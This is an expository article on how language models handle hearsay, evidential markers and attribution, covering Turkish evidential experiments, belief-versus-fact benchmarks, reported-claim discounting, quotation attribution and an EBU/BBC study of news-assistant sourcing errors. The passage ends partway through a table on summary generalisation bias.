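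The main counterexample comes from St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia. Its speakers rejected a sentence meaning "Reportedly they gave me $200, but they didn't give me anything." AnderBois replies that the denial lacked any phrase to signal the change of viewpoint, and that irony, which needs a similar change, also seems not to work in the language. He concedes that this does not settle the matter.

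A model that dropped the marker from the Quechua sentence would attribute to the speaker a claim she rejects. A model that read every report marker as a sign of doubt would be just as wrong. AnderBois stresses that, unless the context suggests otherwise, speakers normally use these markers for claims they seem to accept.

### Seventy-five Turkish speakers and ten models

The two views of evidential markers lead to different predictions about trusted sources. If -mIş marks only the source, people should use it as often for a water cut announced in the city's official text message as for one they heard about from a neighbour. If the endings express commitment, people should use -DI more often when the news came from the official message.

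Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested this on people and models. They wrote sentences missing the final word, such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …", and asked 75 native speakers living in Turkey to complete them. Every test sentence named an outside source, so all the events were hearsay, and only the source's trustworthiness varied. Trusted sources included the Official Gazette and a hospital notice, while distrusted sources included an anonymous Telegram group and a random passer-by. In a separate survey, participants rated the trusted sources as more credible, and the researchers revised or removed items without this difference.

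The speakers gave 1,500 answers for each kind of source. With trusted sources, 48.5% of the answers had -DI and 23.1% had -mIş. With distrusted sources, -DI fell to 36.5% and -mIş rose to 33.9%. The remaining answers, just under 30% in both cases, had neither ending. In sentences with matching content, the odds of -DI rather than -mIş were about twice as high for trusted sources.

So the endings can't mark only the source. Commitment seems to matter too. The result doesn't show that the source is irrelevant, because nobody completed a sentence about something they had seen. Even with distrusted sources, -DI was slightly more common than -mIş, perhaps because "according to" had already marked the claim as a report.

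Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences, half of them with trusted sources, to ten models under three prompts. The first prompt asked for a verb to fill the blank, and the second asked for a word in the past tense. The third offered a choice between the -DI form, always option A, and the -mIş form, always option B. The models ranged in size from a tiny Turkish version of GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and one was tuned for Turkish astrology.

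The table shows the percentage of answers with -DI for trusted sources minus the percentage for distrusted ones, counting only answers with one of the two endings. A negative number means -DI was more common with distrusted sources. The share of usable answers is in brackets.

| | Open blank | Past tense requested | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 15.9 (71%) | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6 (65%) | 13.4 (96%) | 12.6 (97%) |
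| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish | 6.9 (47%) | 2.2 (91%) | 16.0 (100%) |
| Orbita | −14.0 (40%) | 18.1 (22%) | 7.0 (100%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7 (25%) | −3.2 (33%) | 4.0 (100%) |
| Novus-7B | 2.9 (21%) | −9.5 (28%) | 1.0 (100%) |
| WiroAI-8B | −3.7 (17%) | −2.0 (25%) | 4.2 (100%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, astrology | −20.4 (11%) | −9.7 (28%) | 10.9 (100%) |
| GPT-2, Turkish | 0.0 (3%) | 0.0 (5%) | – (1%) |
| Turkcell-7B | 0.0 (1%) | 0.0 (2%) | 7.0 (100%) |
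| Trendyol-7B | – (0%) | – (0%) | 0.0 (100%) |

Most of the models could hardly do the task. Nine of the ten used one of the two endings in fewer than half of their answers with the open blank, and Trendyol's model never used either.

The models' effects were reversed in seven of the 30 combinations of model and prompt, and only one of these reversals was statistically significant. The study's abstract therefore overstates the result by calling the effects "often reversed", a description Jhang repeats. The significant reversal, Orbita's with the open blank (p = 0.018), is itself doubtful because the researchers counted three runs of the same sentence as separate observations for this prompt, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. Orbita's effects were also in the expected direction under the other two prompts.

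Gemma-3-27B did better, with answers that shifted in the human direction under all three prompts. The shift was significant under the second, where the researchers counted each sentence once. Under that prompt, the model used -mIş for 2 of 95 trusted sources and 15 of 97 distrusted ones. The researchers also examined its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. The weight on the phrase naming the source varied with the source's trustworthiness, though differences in phrase length could have affected this.

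When the models had to choose between two forms, no model's effect remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Karakaş and Şimşek also point to accuracy near chance, at 50–58% for the nine models that gave usable answers, where the correct answer is -DI for a trusted source and -mIş for a distrusted one. But this standard is harsh, since the native speakers' own answers score only 58.0% by the same rule, the same as the best model, Gemma-2-9B. That model's shift of 16.0 points also matches the speakers' 15.9 but still failed the corrected test, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the speakers'. All eight models that shifted at all under this prompt did so in the same direction as the speakers. Their results aren't independent, because they read the same sentences, but the pattern suggests that at least some of the models respond weakly to the source.

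Models and people differed more clearly in how often they used -mIş at all. With the open blank, Gemma-3-27B used it in 6% of its usable answers, compared with 40% for the speakers.

The study has no sentences about events the speaker witnessed, so it can't show whether a model would use -DI for what the nurse saw and -mIş for what someone told her. It also tested small, open models, which are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

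### Choosing between "may" and "must"

English has no such ending, but it has many words for degrees of certainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models short stories that called for either "must" or "may". In one story, someone has hidden a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy must be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy may be in either of the others.

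The four models with 7–8 billion weights chose correctly 51–72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The four with 70–72 billion weights were correct 80–95% of the time. The best of them, Qwen2.5-72B, got both versions of a story right 91% of the time. The models did better when the answer was "must", so their more common mistake was to overstate a possibility, much as people who misquoted the addiction letter overstated its evidence.

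The models had more trouble with "know", "believe" and "doubt". In these stories, one character moves an object while another is unaware of it, and the model has to pick the right verb for eight statements about the facts and the characters' beliefs. The best model picked correctly 73% of the time, but no model got all eight statements right for more than 6% of the stories. All the models did better on statements of fact than on statements of belief. This suggests that models may also struggle with hearsay, which requires keeping one person's claim apart from the facts, but Li and colleagues did not test hearsay.

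Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, did test "I've heard that" and found that it made models neither significantly more nor less likely than other phrasings to accept a false claim. Their models had at most 30 billion weights. The most capable closed model in tests of this kind seems to be GPT-4.1, from 2025. Lee, Kang and Song (2025), in *Assessing GPT models' Sensitivity to Epistemic Meanings in Korean Periphrastic Construction*, asked it to judge how much certainty various Korean expressions convey. Without context, it consistently answered 50%. No one seems to have published a test of whether a frontier model of 2026 picks the right hearsay marker, so newer models may not share the small models' failures.

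### What survives translation

Translators have to add a word such as "apparently" when they put *oksijen bitmiş* into English, or they lose the information about how the speaker knew. They have to choose an ending when they translate "the oxygen ran out" into Turkish, although the English may not show which one fits.

Japanese creates a similar difficulty with other people's feelings. A speaker can't normally say that her mother is cold, only that she seems cold or is showing signs of it. In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 translate "My mother is cold" 100 times, then did the same with "embarrassed", "lonely" and "in pain" in place of "cold". Only 32 of the 400 translations were grammatical. Weblab, a model specialised in Japanese that is generally weaker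 than Llama 3, got 206 right.

Gambardella and colleagues blame tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces. Llama 3 breaks some of the required forms into fragments and so assigns them very low probabilities. In a test without translation, it gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one when it split the words cleanly. But it also mistranslated "cold" and "in pain", which it does split cleanly, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in an example they give. However, these markers mean "seems", not "reportedly", and both models are old.

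People also lose evidential meaning in translation. In Tosun and Filipović (2022), *Lost in translation, apparently*, Turkish–English bilinguals translated firsthand statements more accurately than non-firsthand ones in both directions. Tosun adds that those who had learned English early in life tended to ignore the non-firsthand marking when they translated into English. *The appearance of Turkish grammatical evidentials in fictional narratives* compares Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red* with its professional English translation and finds that the indirect marking often disappears. A novel may be a poor guide to other texts, though, since Simeonova and Arslan (2025), in *From Fables to Newspapers*, found that the use of Turkish evidentials varies between genres, including news and police reports.

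In 2024, Tosun asked 36 bilinguals to judge machine translations between Turkish and English. Those who had learned English after the age of 12 were better at telling whether a translation was accurate, especially for firsthand statements. But Tosun had deliberately made half of the translations wrong, so the experiment can't show how often translation software makes such mistakes. No one seems to have counted how often current models drop -mIş, the Turkish suffix that can mark hearsay, when they translate into English. Until someone does, a researcher who reads Turkish news in machine translation can't assume that a statement with no sign of hearsay had none in the original.

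## Does a model give a reported claim less weight than a stated one?

English speakers often mark hearsay with a verb, and verbs differ in what they commit the speaker to. Someone who writes "The manager knows that the ward ran out of oxygen" vouches for the shortage herself, because nobody can know something false, but if she writes "said" instead of "knows", she vouches only for the manager's words. Linguists call verbs such as "know", "realise" and "learn" factive. The commitment remains when a factive verb is negated, so "The manager doesn't know that the ward ran out" still implies that it did, whereas "The manager didn't say that the ward ran out" doesn't imply that it did or didn't.

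Researchers were testing language models on this question before chatbots became popular, usually with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. As Jhang recounts, Ross and Pavlick used 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs in 2019 and found that both people and BERT, an early Google model, tended to treat the claim after the verb as true. The CommitmentBank, a dataset from the same year, records how committed a speaker seems to a claim that appears under a negation, in a question, after "if" or with a word like "might". Other researchers then used it to test models.

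In these tests, the model labels or rates the claim itself. The tests don't show how much a reported claim affects the model's judgement of something else, which matters more to someone who asks a model to weigh evidence.

### Something learned and something someone said

Jhang measured that effect with a collection of everyday scenes. Each item has a photo caption, a hypothesis about the scene and two extra sentences, one making the hypothesis more likely and one making it less likely. In one item a woman is using a computer, and an extra sentence puts her at a counter in an Apple store, which suggests the computer is a display model.

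The model first gives a probability for the hypothesis from the caption alone. In a separate conversation it reads the caption and one extra sentence, introduced by "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and gives a probability again. Jhang then averages how far the two extra sentences moved the probability in the expected directions:

movement = ½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

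p₀ is the probability from the caption alone, p₊ the probability after the strengthening sentence and p₋ the probability after the weakening one. With the "learned" wording, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol's probability rose by 25.9 points and fell by 24.7, an average movement of 25.3. With the "someone said" wording, it rose by 23.3 and fell by 16.5, an average of 19.9. Presenting the sentences as reported therefore reduced the average movement by 5.4 points, or about a fifth.

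Jhang tested 13 models in 15 configurations, running two of the models in two ways each. Jhang used 240 scenes for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 on a local computer and 120 for the rest. The table gives the movement for learned sentences, the points lost when someone said them, and that loss as a share of the movement. The last column shows how often the probability moved in the wrong direction, where Jhang gives both rates.

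| Configuration | Movement, learned | Points lost | Share lost | Wrong direction, learned → said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.8 | 7.6 | 31% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 | 22% | – |
| GLM-4-9B | 19.2 | 5.6 | 29% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 24% | 16.3% → 22.1% |
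| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% | 5.0% → 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, online | 18.7 | 3.8 | 20% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Xing4.0-29B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 16% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 18.6 | 2.0 | 11% | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | −3% | – |

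The loss was statistically significant in every configuration except the last two. In a smaller exploratory run with 30 scenes, all 20 configurations, including those two, moved less after a report. So the wording affects the models, but only modestly. Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference of interest, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's loss was clearly above it. More reasoning did not help either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 4.1 points at both levels of effort.

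The discount also depended on whether the sentence supported the hypothesis. When it did, OLMo-2 moved 4.7 points if the sentence was reported and 14.4 if it was stated. When the sentence counted against the hypothesis, OLMo-2 moved just as far either way. GPT-6.1 Sol's discount came mostly from sentences that counted against the hypothesis. A reader who simply trusted the speaker less would have no obvious reason to treat supporting and opposing sentences so differently.

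Another measurement suggests that the stronger models notice hearsay. Jhang also asked the models for five probability estimates at once, each with a weight, and measured how widely they spread. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates spread 6–11% more widely after a report than after a learned sentence, as they would if the report made the models less certain. But the differences were under one point, and Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results. In the local Qwen3-8B, the estimates spread less widely after a report.

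### Answers that moved the wrong way

In all seven configurations with both rates, reported wording made more answers move in the wrong direction than stated wording did. In an item about college football players, Gemma 4 26B's answer started at 80% and fell to 0% when it "learned" that the players were all 10 years old, but rose to 100% when someone said so. Ignoring such an implausible remark would have been reasonable, but that should have left the answer near 80%.

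By Bayes' rule, a report counts against its own content only if people are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true (a likelihood ratio below 1). A known liar might meet this condition, but nothing in the prompt suggests one. Jhang offers two explanations. Models may have learned that people sometimes say "someone said" to hint that they don't believe a claim. Or the model may start reasoning about the conversation in which someone made the claim, instead of about the scene.

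There is some evidence that a verb can hint that a belief is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". This is only loosely comparable to reported claims, because "said" describes a speech act and "thinks" describes a belief.

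Noise probably explains part of the increase too. When Jhang asked the local Qwen3-8B the same question twice, its answers differed by 9.6 points on average. If a report shrinks the true movement while the noise stays the same, more answers will move in the wrong direction by chance. Noise is a less convincing explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose repeated answers differed by only 2.3 points. Some "wrong" moves may also be right, because the people who checked the weakening sentences in the original dataset thought that about 8.9% of them strengthened the hypothesis.

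### The right discount depends on the speaker

These results don't show whether the models discounted reports too much or too little. The dataset doesn't specify a correct discount, and Jhang had no human answers to the same prompts for comparison. Human answers would show only how much people discount reports, not how much they should, which depends on who made the report.

The oxygen case can show how. Suppose the hypothesis is that the hospital moved patients elsewhere on Tuesday, which is 80% likely if the ward ran out of oxygen and 10% likely if it didn't. If c is the probability that the ward ran out, then:

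P(patients moved) = 0.8 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.7 × c

This assumes that a report matters only through what it reveals about the oxygen. Let u be the value of c before any report. Learning for certain that the ward ran out raises c from u to 1, so the probability that patients moved goes up by 0.7 × (1 − u). A report that raises c only part of the way loses the rest of that movement, which is 0.7 × (1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives the share lost:

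share lost = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − u)

This is the doubt that remains after the report divided by the doubt before it. The 80% and 10% have dropped out, so the discount depends only on how convincing the report is and how likely the shortage seemed beforehand. With the invented figures from the first section, where the odds of a shortage started at 1 to 10, the results are:

| What the reader has | Chance that the ward ran out | Chance that patients moved | Share of movement lost |
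|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 9% | 16% | – |
| Certain knowledge | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| The nurse's interview | 67% | 57% | 37% |
| The newspaper's report of it | 43% | 40% | 63% |
| The word of someone who would say it either way | 9% | 16% | 100% |

A discount of 37% would be right for the nurse, too small for the newspaper and far too small for the last speaker. A model that applied any single discount to every report would be wrong about most speakers.

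The formula also gives a rough interpretation of Jhang's results. In the 13 configurations with a significant loss, the movement shrank by 11–37%. If the models treated "learned" as certain, a report from an unnamed "someone" removed 63–89% of the doubt on average, at least as much as the nurse's interview removes here. That seems like a lot of trust to place in an anonymous speaker. It may not be a mistake, though, because most of the extra sentences are ordinary details that people seldom invent, such as a woman being in an Apple store.

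The wording also limits the comparison. "Learned" is a factive verb, so the prompt guarantees that the sentence is true, as Jhang acknowledges. The experiment therefore compares a guaranteed claim with an anonymous rumour. It does not test the sentence without an introduction, which is how most claims appear in a document. Comparing the rumour with a plain sentence might well show an even smaller difference in weight.

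### The World Factbook and somebody's brother

Jhang's speaker has no name or position. Du and colleagues varied the source as well as the wording, in a test of 19 ways of expressing a belief. Three of these present a claim as coming from elsewhere:

- an appeal to authority, as in "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London"
- a belief report, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London"
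- hearsay, as in "I've heard that London is the capital of France"

Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one and wrote the false claim in 19 ways, including plain statements, commands, sarcasm and the tone of an adult talking to a child. After reading that London is the capital of France, for example, a model answered whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. It counted as accepting the claim only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London, and as rejecting it only if it answered the reverse. The researchers left out facts that a model got wrong without the false claim, and dropped two of their 18 models that got too few of the facts right.

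On average across the remaining 16 models, appeals to authority ranked significantly above chance in persuasiveness, belief reports ranked significantly below it, and hearsay did not differ significantly from it. So the models did not treat all secondhand claims alike. They gave more weight to a reference book than to a brother, which is generally sensible, although the claims from both were false here.

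Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France" were also among the more persuasive forms. A model that answers "yes" after "suppose" may only be accepting the premise hypothetically, and the measure can't distinguish that from believing the claim. Similarly, some of the effect of "according to" could arise because the model interprets the question as being about what the World Factbook contains.

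The ranking also doesn't directly show whether hearsay persuades less than a plain statement. Du and colleagues compared each form with a random ordering of all 19, not hearsay with a plain statement. The models had also already learned the right answers. A model whose answer didn't change after "I've heard that" may have been relying on learned facts about France, regardless of the source, and larger Llama and Gemma models were in fact harder to persuade overall. In Jhang's scenes, the models had no such facts to rely on, so the scenes better test the effect of the wording.

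### Asking a model what the user believes

To discount a report, a reader must first separate what the speaker claims from what is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

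GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the claim was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that". For false beliefs, GPT-4o and the models released after it were right 95% of the time in the third person and 62.6% in the first. Older models were right 79% and 52.5% of the time, respectively.

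That contrast is reassuring for someone who uses a model to read documents, where nearly all the claims belong to third parties. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the newer models' accuracy drops by only 1.6% when a third person's belief is false instead of true. Errors occur mainly when the user holds the false belief, perhaps because answering "yes" to the user sounds too much like agreeing with the claim.

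The first-person result may reflect a tendency to correct false claims rather than a failure to understand them. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who says he believes that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth. To do so, the model must have identified the claim, and many users would want the correction. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says he thinks that correcting a falsehood is fine, but that a model should first register what the speaker believes.

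Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested whether the models lack the ability or answer the wrong question. They gave the first-person task to ten open models and added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models' accuracy on false beliefs was:

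| Instruction | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Must check facts | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 56.8% |
| Must not check facts | 80.7% |

So the models could usually do the task when something stopped them from checking the claim. All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so that reminder alone can't explain why their results differed. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When the reasoning included a fact-check of a false claim, the final answer was right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other kinds of reasoning. For example, when a user supposed that a Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B corrected this to Urban II and Muslim rule, and answered no.

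The correct answer is always yes, so a model that became more inclined to say yes would score higher without understanding anything better. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options and found that the models weren't just picking the first one. They didn't include any questions whose correct answer was no, but list them as future work.

Their study is also the best evidence on newer models, and it doesn't show the problem disappearing with time. Qwen 3.5 35B, from 2026, recognised only 33% of the user's false beliefs when they were phrased with the verb "believe", while the older and much smaller Gemma 3 4B recognised 79%. The Qwen model reached 96% when told not to check facts, but Gemma 3 27B reached 97% without that instruction. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, and the closed models in KaBLE, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are long out of date.

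The phrasing also mattered a great deal. Averaged over the ten models, the gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 points with "I believe", 50 with "I vaguely remember" and −14 with "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim also included "was told" and "read online", and report that the gap stayed large for this whole group of phrases about sources. These phrases are closer to testimony than "I believe" is. A user who was told something false was still told it, and a model that denies this has confused "S said that p" with "p". The first-person task can't show how often that happens when the speaker is a third party, such as the nurse.

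### Applying the legal definition

Courts need a finer distinction than the one between a claim and a report of it. LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a task in which the model reads a legal issue and a piece of evidence, then decides whether the evidence is hearsay under the US federal rules.

The nurse's interview shows why the word "said" is not enough to identify hearsay. In her lawsuit against the hospital, the recording is hearsay if it is offered to prove the shortage, but not if it is offered to prove that she spoke to the press. A model that looked only for reporting verbs would give the same answer in both cases and get one wrong. It would also miss hearsay without words. If a reporter asks the nurse whether the ward ran out and she nods, the nod counts as a statement.

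A good score on this task would show that a model can recognise hearsay when asked, but not that it gives hearsay the right weight. The test has only two answers, like the judge's choice to admit the interview or exclude it under the rule. A historian or a journalist has to decide how much to believe the nurse, and may reasonably give her account considerable weight even though her interview is hearsay.

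## Do models keep straight who said what when they quote and summarise?

A model may weigh the nurse's account sensibly and still lose track of her when it writes. Suppose it summarises a newspaper article that quotes her and also reports what the health ministry and the hospital's manager said. It could make four different errors:

| Error | In the article | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | The nurse said that the ward ran out | The manager said that the ward ran out |
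| Altered or invented words | "We ran out on Tuesday," the nurse said | "We had nothing left for our patients," the nurse said |
| Lost attribution | The ministry said that supplies were normal | Supplies were normal |
| Collapsed chain | The ministry said that the manager had told it of a late delivery | The ministry said that a delivery was late |

Naming the wrong speaker sends the reader to someone who may know nothing about the ward. If the words are altered, the reader can still find the right person, but she may not stand by what is attributed to her. Dropping the attribution leaves a secondhand report as a claim with no source. If a summary leaves out the manager, the ministry seems to vouch for the late delivery, although it only passed on what he told it. Leaving out the ministry instead, as in "The manager said that a delivery was late", hides the risk that the ministry misreported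 him.

### One event, several points of view

To test whether a model can separate these points of view, researchers need texts in which people have already done so. FactBank, a collection of English newspaper texts that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009, labels how certain each event is for the writer and, separately, for each person or organisation whose view the writer reports. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the labels with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers":

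| Event | For the writer | For Trurit, according to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Trurit said something | True | – |
| Trurit is phasing out the routers | Unknown | True |

Trurit is a nested source because readers see its view only through the writer's. Sources can nest more deeply. In the late-delivery example, the journalist vouches for what the ministry said, the ministry for what the manager told it, and only the manager vouches for the delivery.

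The labels depend on whether the verb is factive, like "knows", or non-factive, like "said". *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) describes DeFacto, an algorithm that works out the labels by following the effect of such words through each layer of a sentence.

Murzaku and Rambow gave seven language models the same task without training them for it. A model had to identify each event, its source and its label, and an answer counted only if all three matched FactBank. The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of FactBank's answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The more successful of two set-ups used a smaller model, trained for the purpose, to pick out the events first. In that set-up, the best score for the writer's point of view was 78.9, from OpenAI's o1, and the best for nested sources was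 25.3, from DeepSeek R1.

R1's low score also reflects other kinds of error, so it doesn't mean that R1 confused the speakers three times out of four. Of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow list for its nested answers, 150 concerned which words count as events, which partly depends on FactBank's conventions. But R1 scored 77.6 for the writer's point of view with the same list of events, so those conventions can't easily explain the whole gap. The largest single group, 123 errors, had the wrong source. Often R1 gave the writer instead of the person quoted, or failed to work out what a pronoun such as "it" referred to. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

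Models do far better when the text marks the quotation and they only have to identify the speaker. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, tested this on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. Their best system identified the right speaker 94.5% of the time. It is an encoder, a model that analyses text but doesn't write it, and it attributes many quotations at once from a long stretch of the novel. They think this helps because the model can still connect a "she" to a name that appeared much earlier. They describe large language models' results as strong too, but their system is over 1,000 times faster.

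Quotation marks make dialogue in a novel easier to attribute than paraphrase in a news report, because they show where each character's words begin and end. When a journalist paraphrases a ministry, the model has to infer how much of the paragraph is still the ministry's view.

### Tying a claim to its holder

Researchers have begun to work out how a model keeps such pairings apart within a prompt, which they call binding. They usually study it with simple objects. For example, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text that describes a green square and a blue circle. To say what colour the square is, a model must connect "square" with "green", not the nearby "blue".

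As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. Feng and Steinhardt changed these activations and observed the effect on the model's answers. They concluded that the model adds the same pattern of numbers, which they call a binding ID vector, to two words that belong together. If a text describes a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" carry one pattern and "blue" and "circle" carry another. They found this in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The closer together two patterns are, the harder it is for the model to tell the pairs apart.

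Part of a model's activations represents the order in which things appear in a text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which coffee is in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. When they edited that part of the activations, the model tended to connect a box with the contents of another box.

A claim has a holder as well as a subject and a content, so two-part pairings aren't enough. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studies stories in which characters act on objects without knowing what the others are doing, and asks what one of them believes. The proposed mechanism works in steps:

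1. The model gives each character, object and state a marker for its place in the order, so that Bob is the first character and Carla the second.
2. It stores copies of the character's marker and the object's marker together with the marker for the state, which ties all three together.
3. When a question mentions Bob and an object, the model looks back for that combination and retrieves the marker for the state.
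4. It uses that marker to look back again and retrieve the word for the state, which is the answer.

A similar mechanism could tie "the nurse", "the oxygen" and "ran out" together and keep them apart from the ministry's claim that supplies were normal. But the characters in these stories form beliefs by acting, and none of these experiments tested what happens when one speaker reports another's words.

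*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by position worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. There the models depended on other mechanisms, which use the paired items themselves instead of their positions. If models bind speakers to their quotes in the same way, they should be most likely to confuse speakers in the middle of an article that quotes many people. This would be easy to test with invented news stories.

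A model that binds each statement to its speaker may still leave the speaker out of a summary, because a request for a summary doesn't force it to retrieve that pairing as the questions in these experiments do.

### Four assistants answer questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest test of attribution in everyday use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them.

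Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of the answers. These answers had missing sources, sources that didn't contain the claim, or credits that nobody could verify. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source, using a phrase like "according to RTVE", but linked to a different source or to none. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

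Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. The 12% isn't directly comparable with the 16.9% error rate for human authors in medicine, because it is a share of answers, and one answer may contain several quotations.

The broadcasters' examples include all four errors. Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

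Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts", which is a mild change. Another misquotation was more serious. The European Parliament had said of Türkiye that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying they "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a verdict on the country.

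Copilot stated as fact that the new US tariffs matched those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had disputed it. Copilot also credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of how climate change affects forest fires in Los Angeles, when ZDF had only reported the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The EBU and BBC toolkit that accompanies the study lists incorrect attribution of secondary or syndicated content as a separate error.

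Losing attributions seems less common than the other sourcing problems. The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers. But an answer that states an opinion as fact is hard to spot without reading the source. The rate also ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, which suggests the journalists didn't all judge answers the same way.

There are other reasons for caution. The broadcasters began their questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which may have encouraged assistants to name a broadcaster even when they had not used its reporting. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The assistants have also changed since. Between December 2024 and mid-2025 alone, the share of the BBC's answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%,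 and the share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%.

No one seems to have published a successor. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July news report, still gives the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are not error rates for the assistants of December 2026.

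### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A summary can also keep the source's name but remove the words that limit the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some of the participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
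- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one study becomes what happens in general
- turning a finding into a recommendation

All three tie the claim less closely to the study behind it. "The drug reduced pain in 60% of the participants" reports what some researchers observed, while "the drug reduces pain" is a claim about the drug. Writers who cited the 1980 letter on addiction made a similar change when they left out that its patients were in hospital.

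Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did, under a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step and a request to avoid inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
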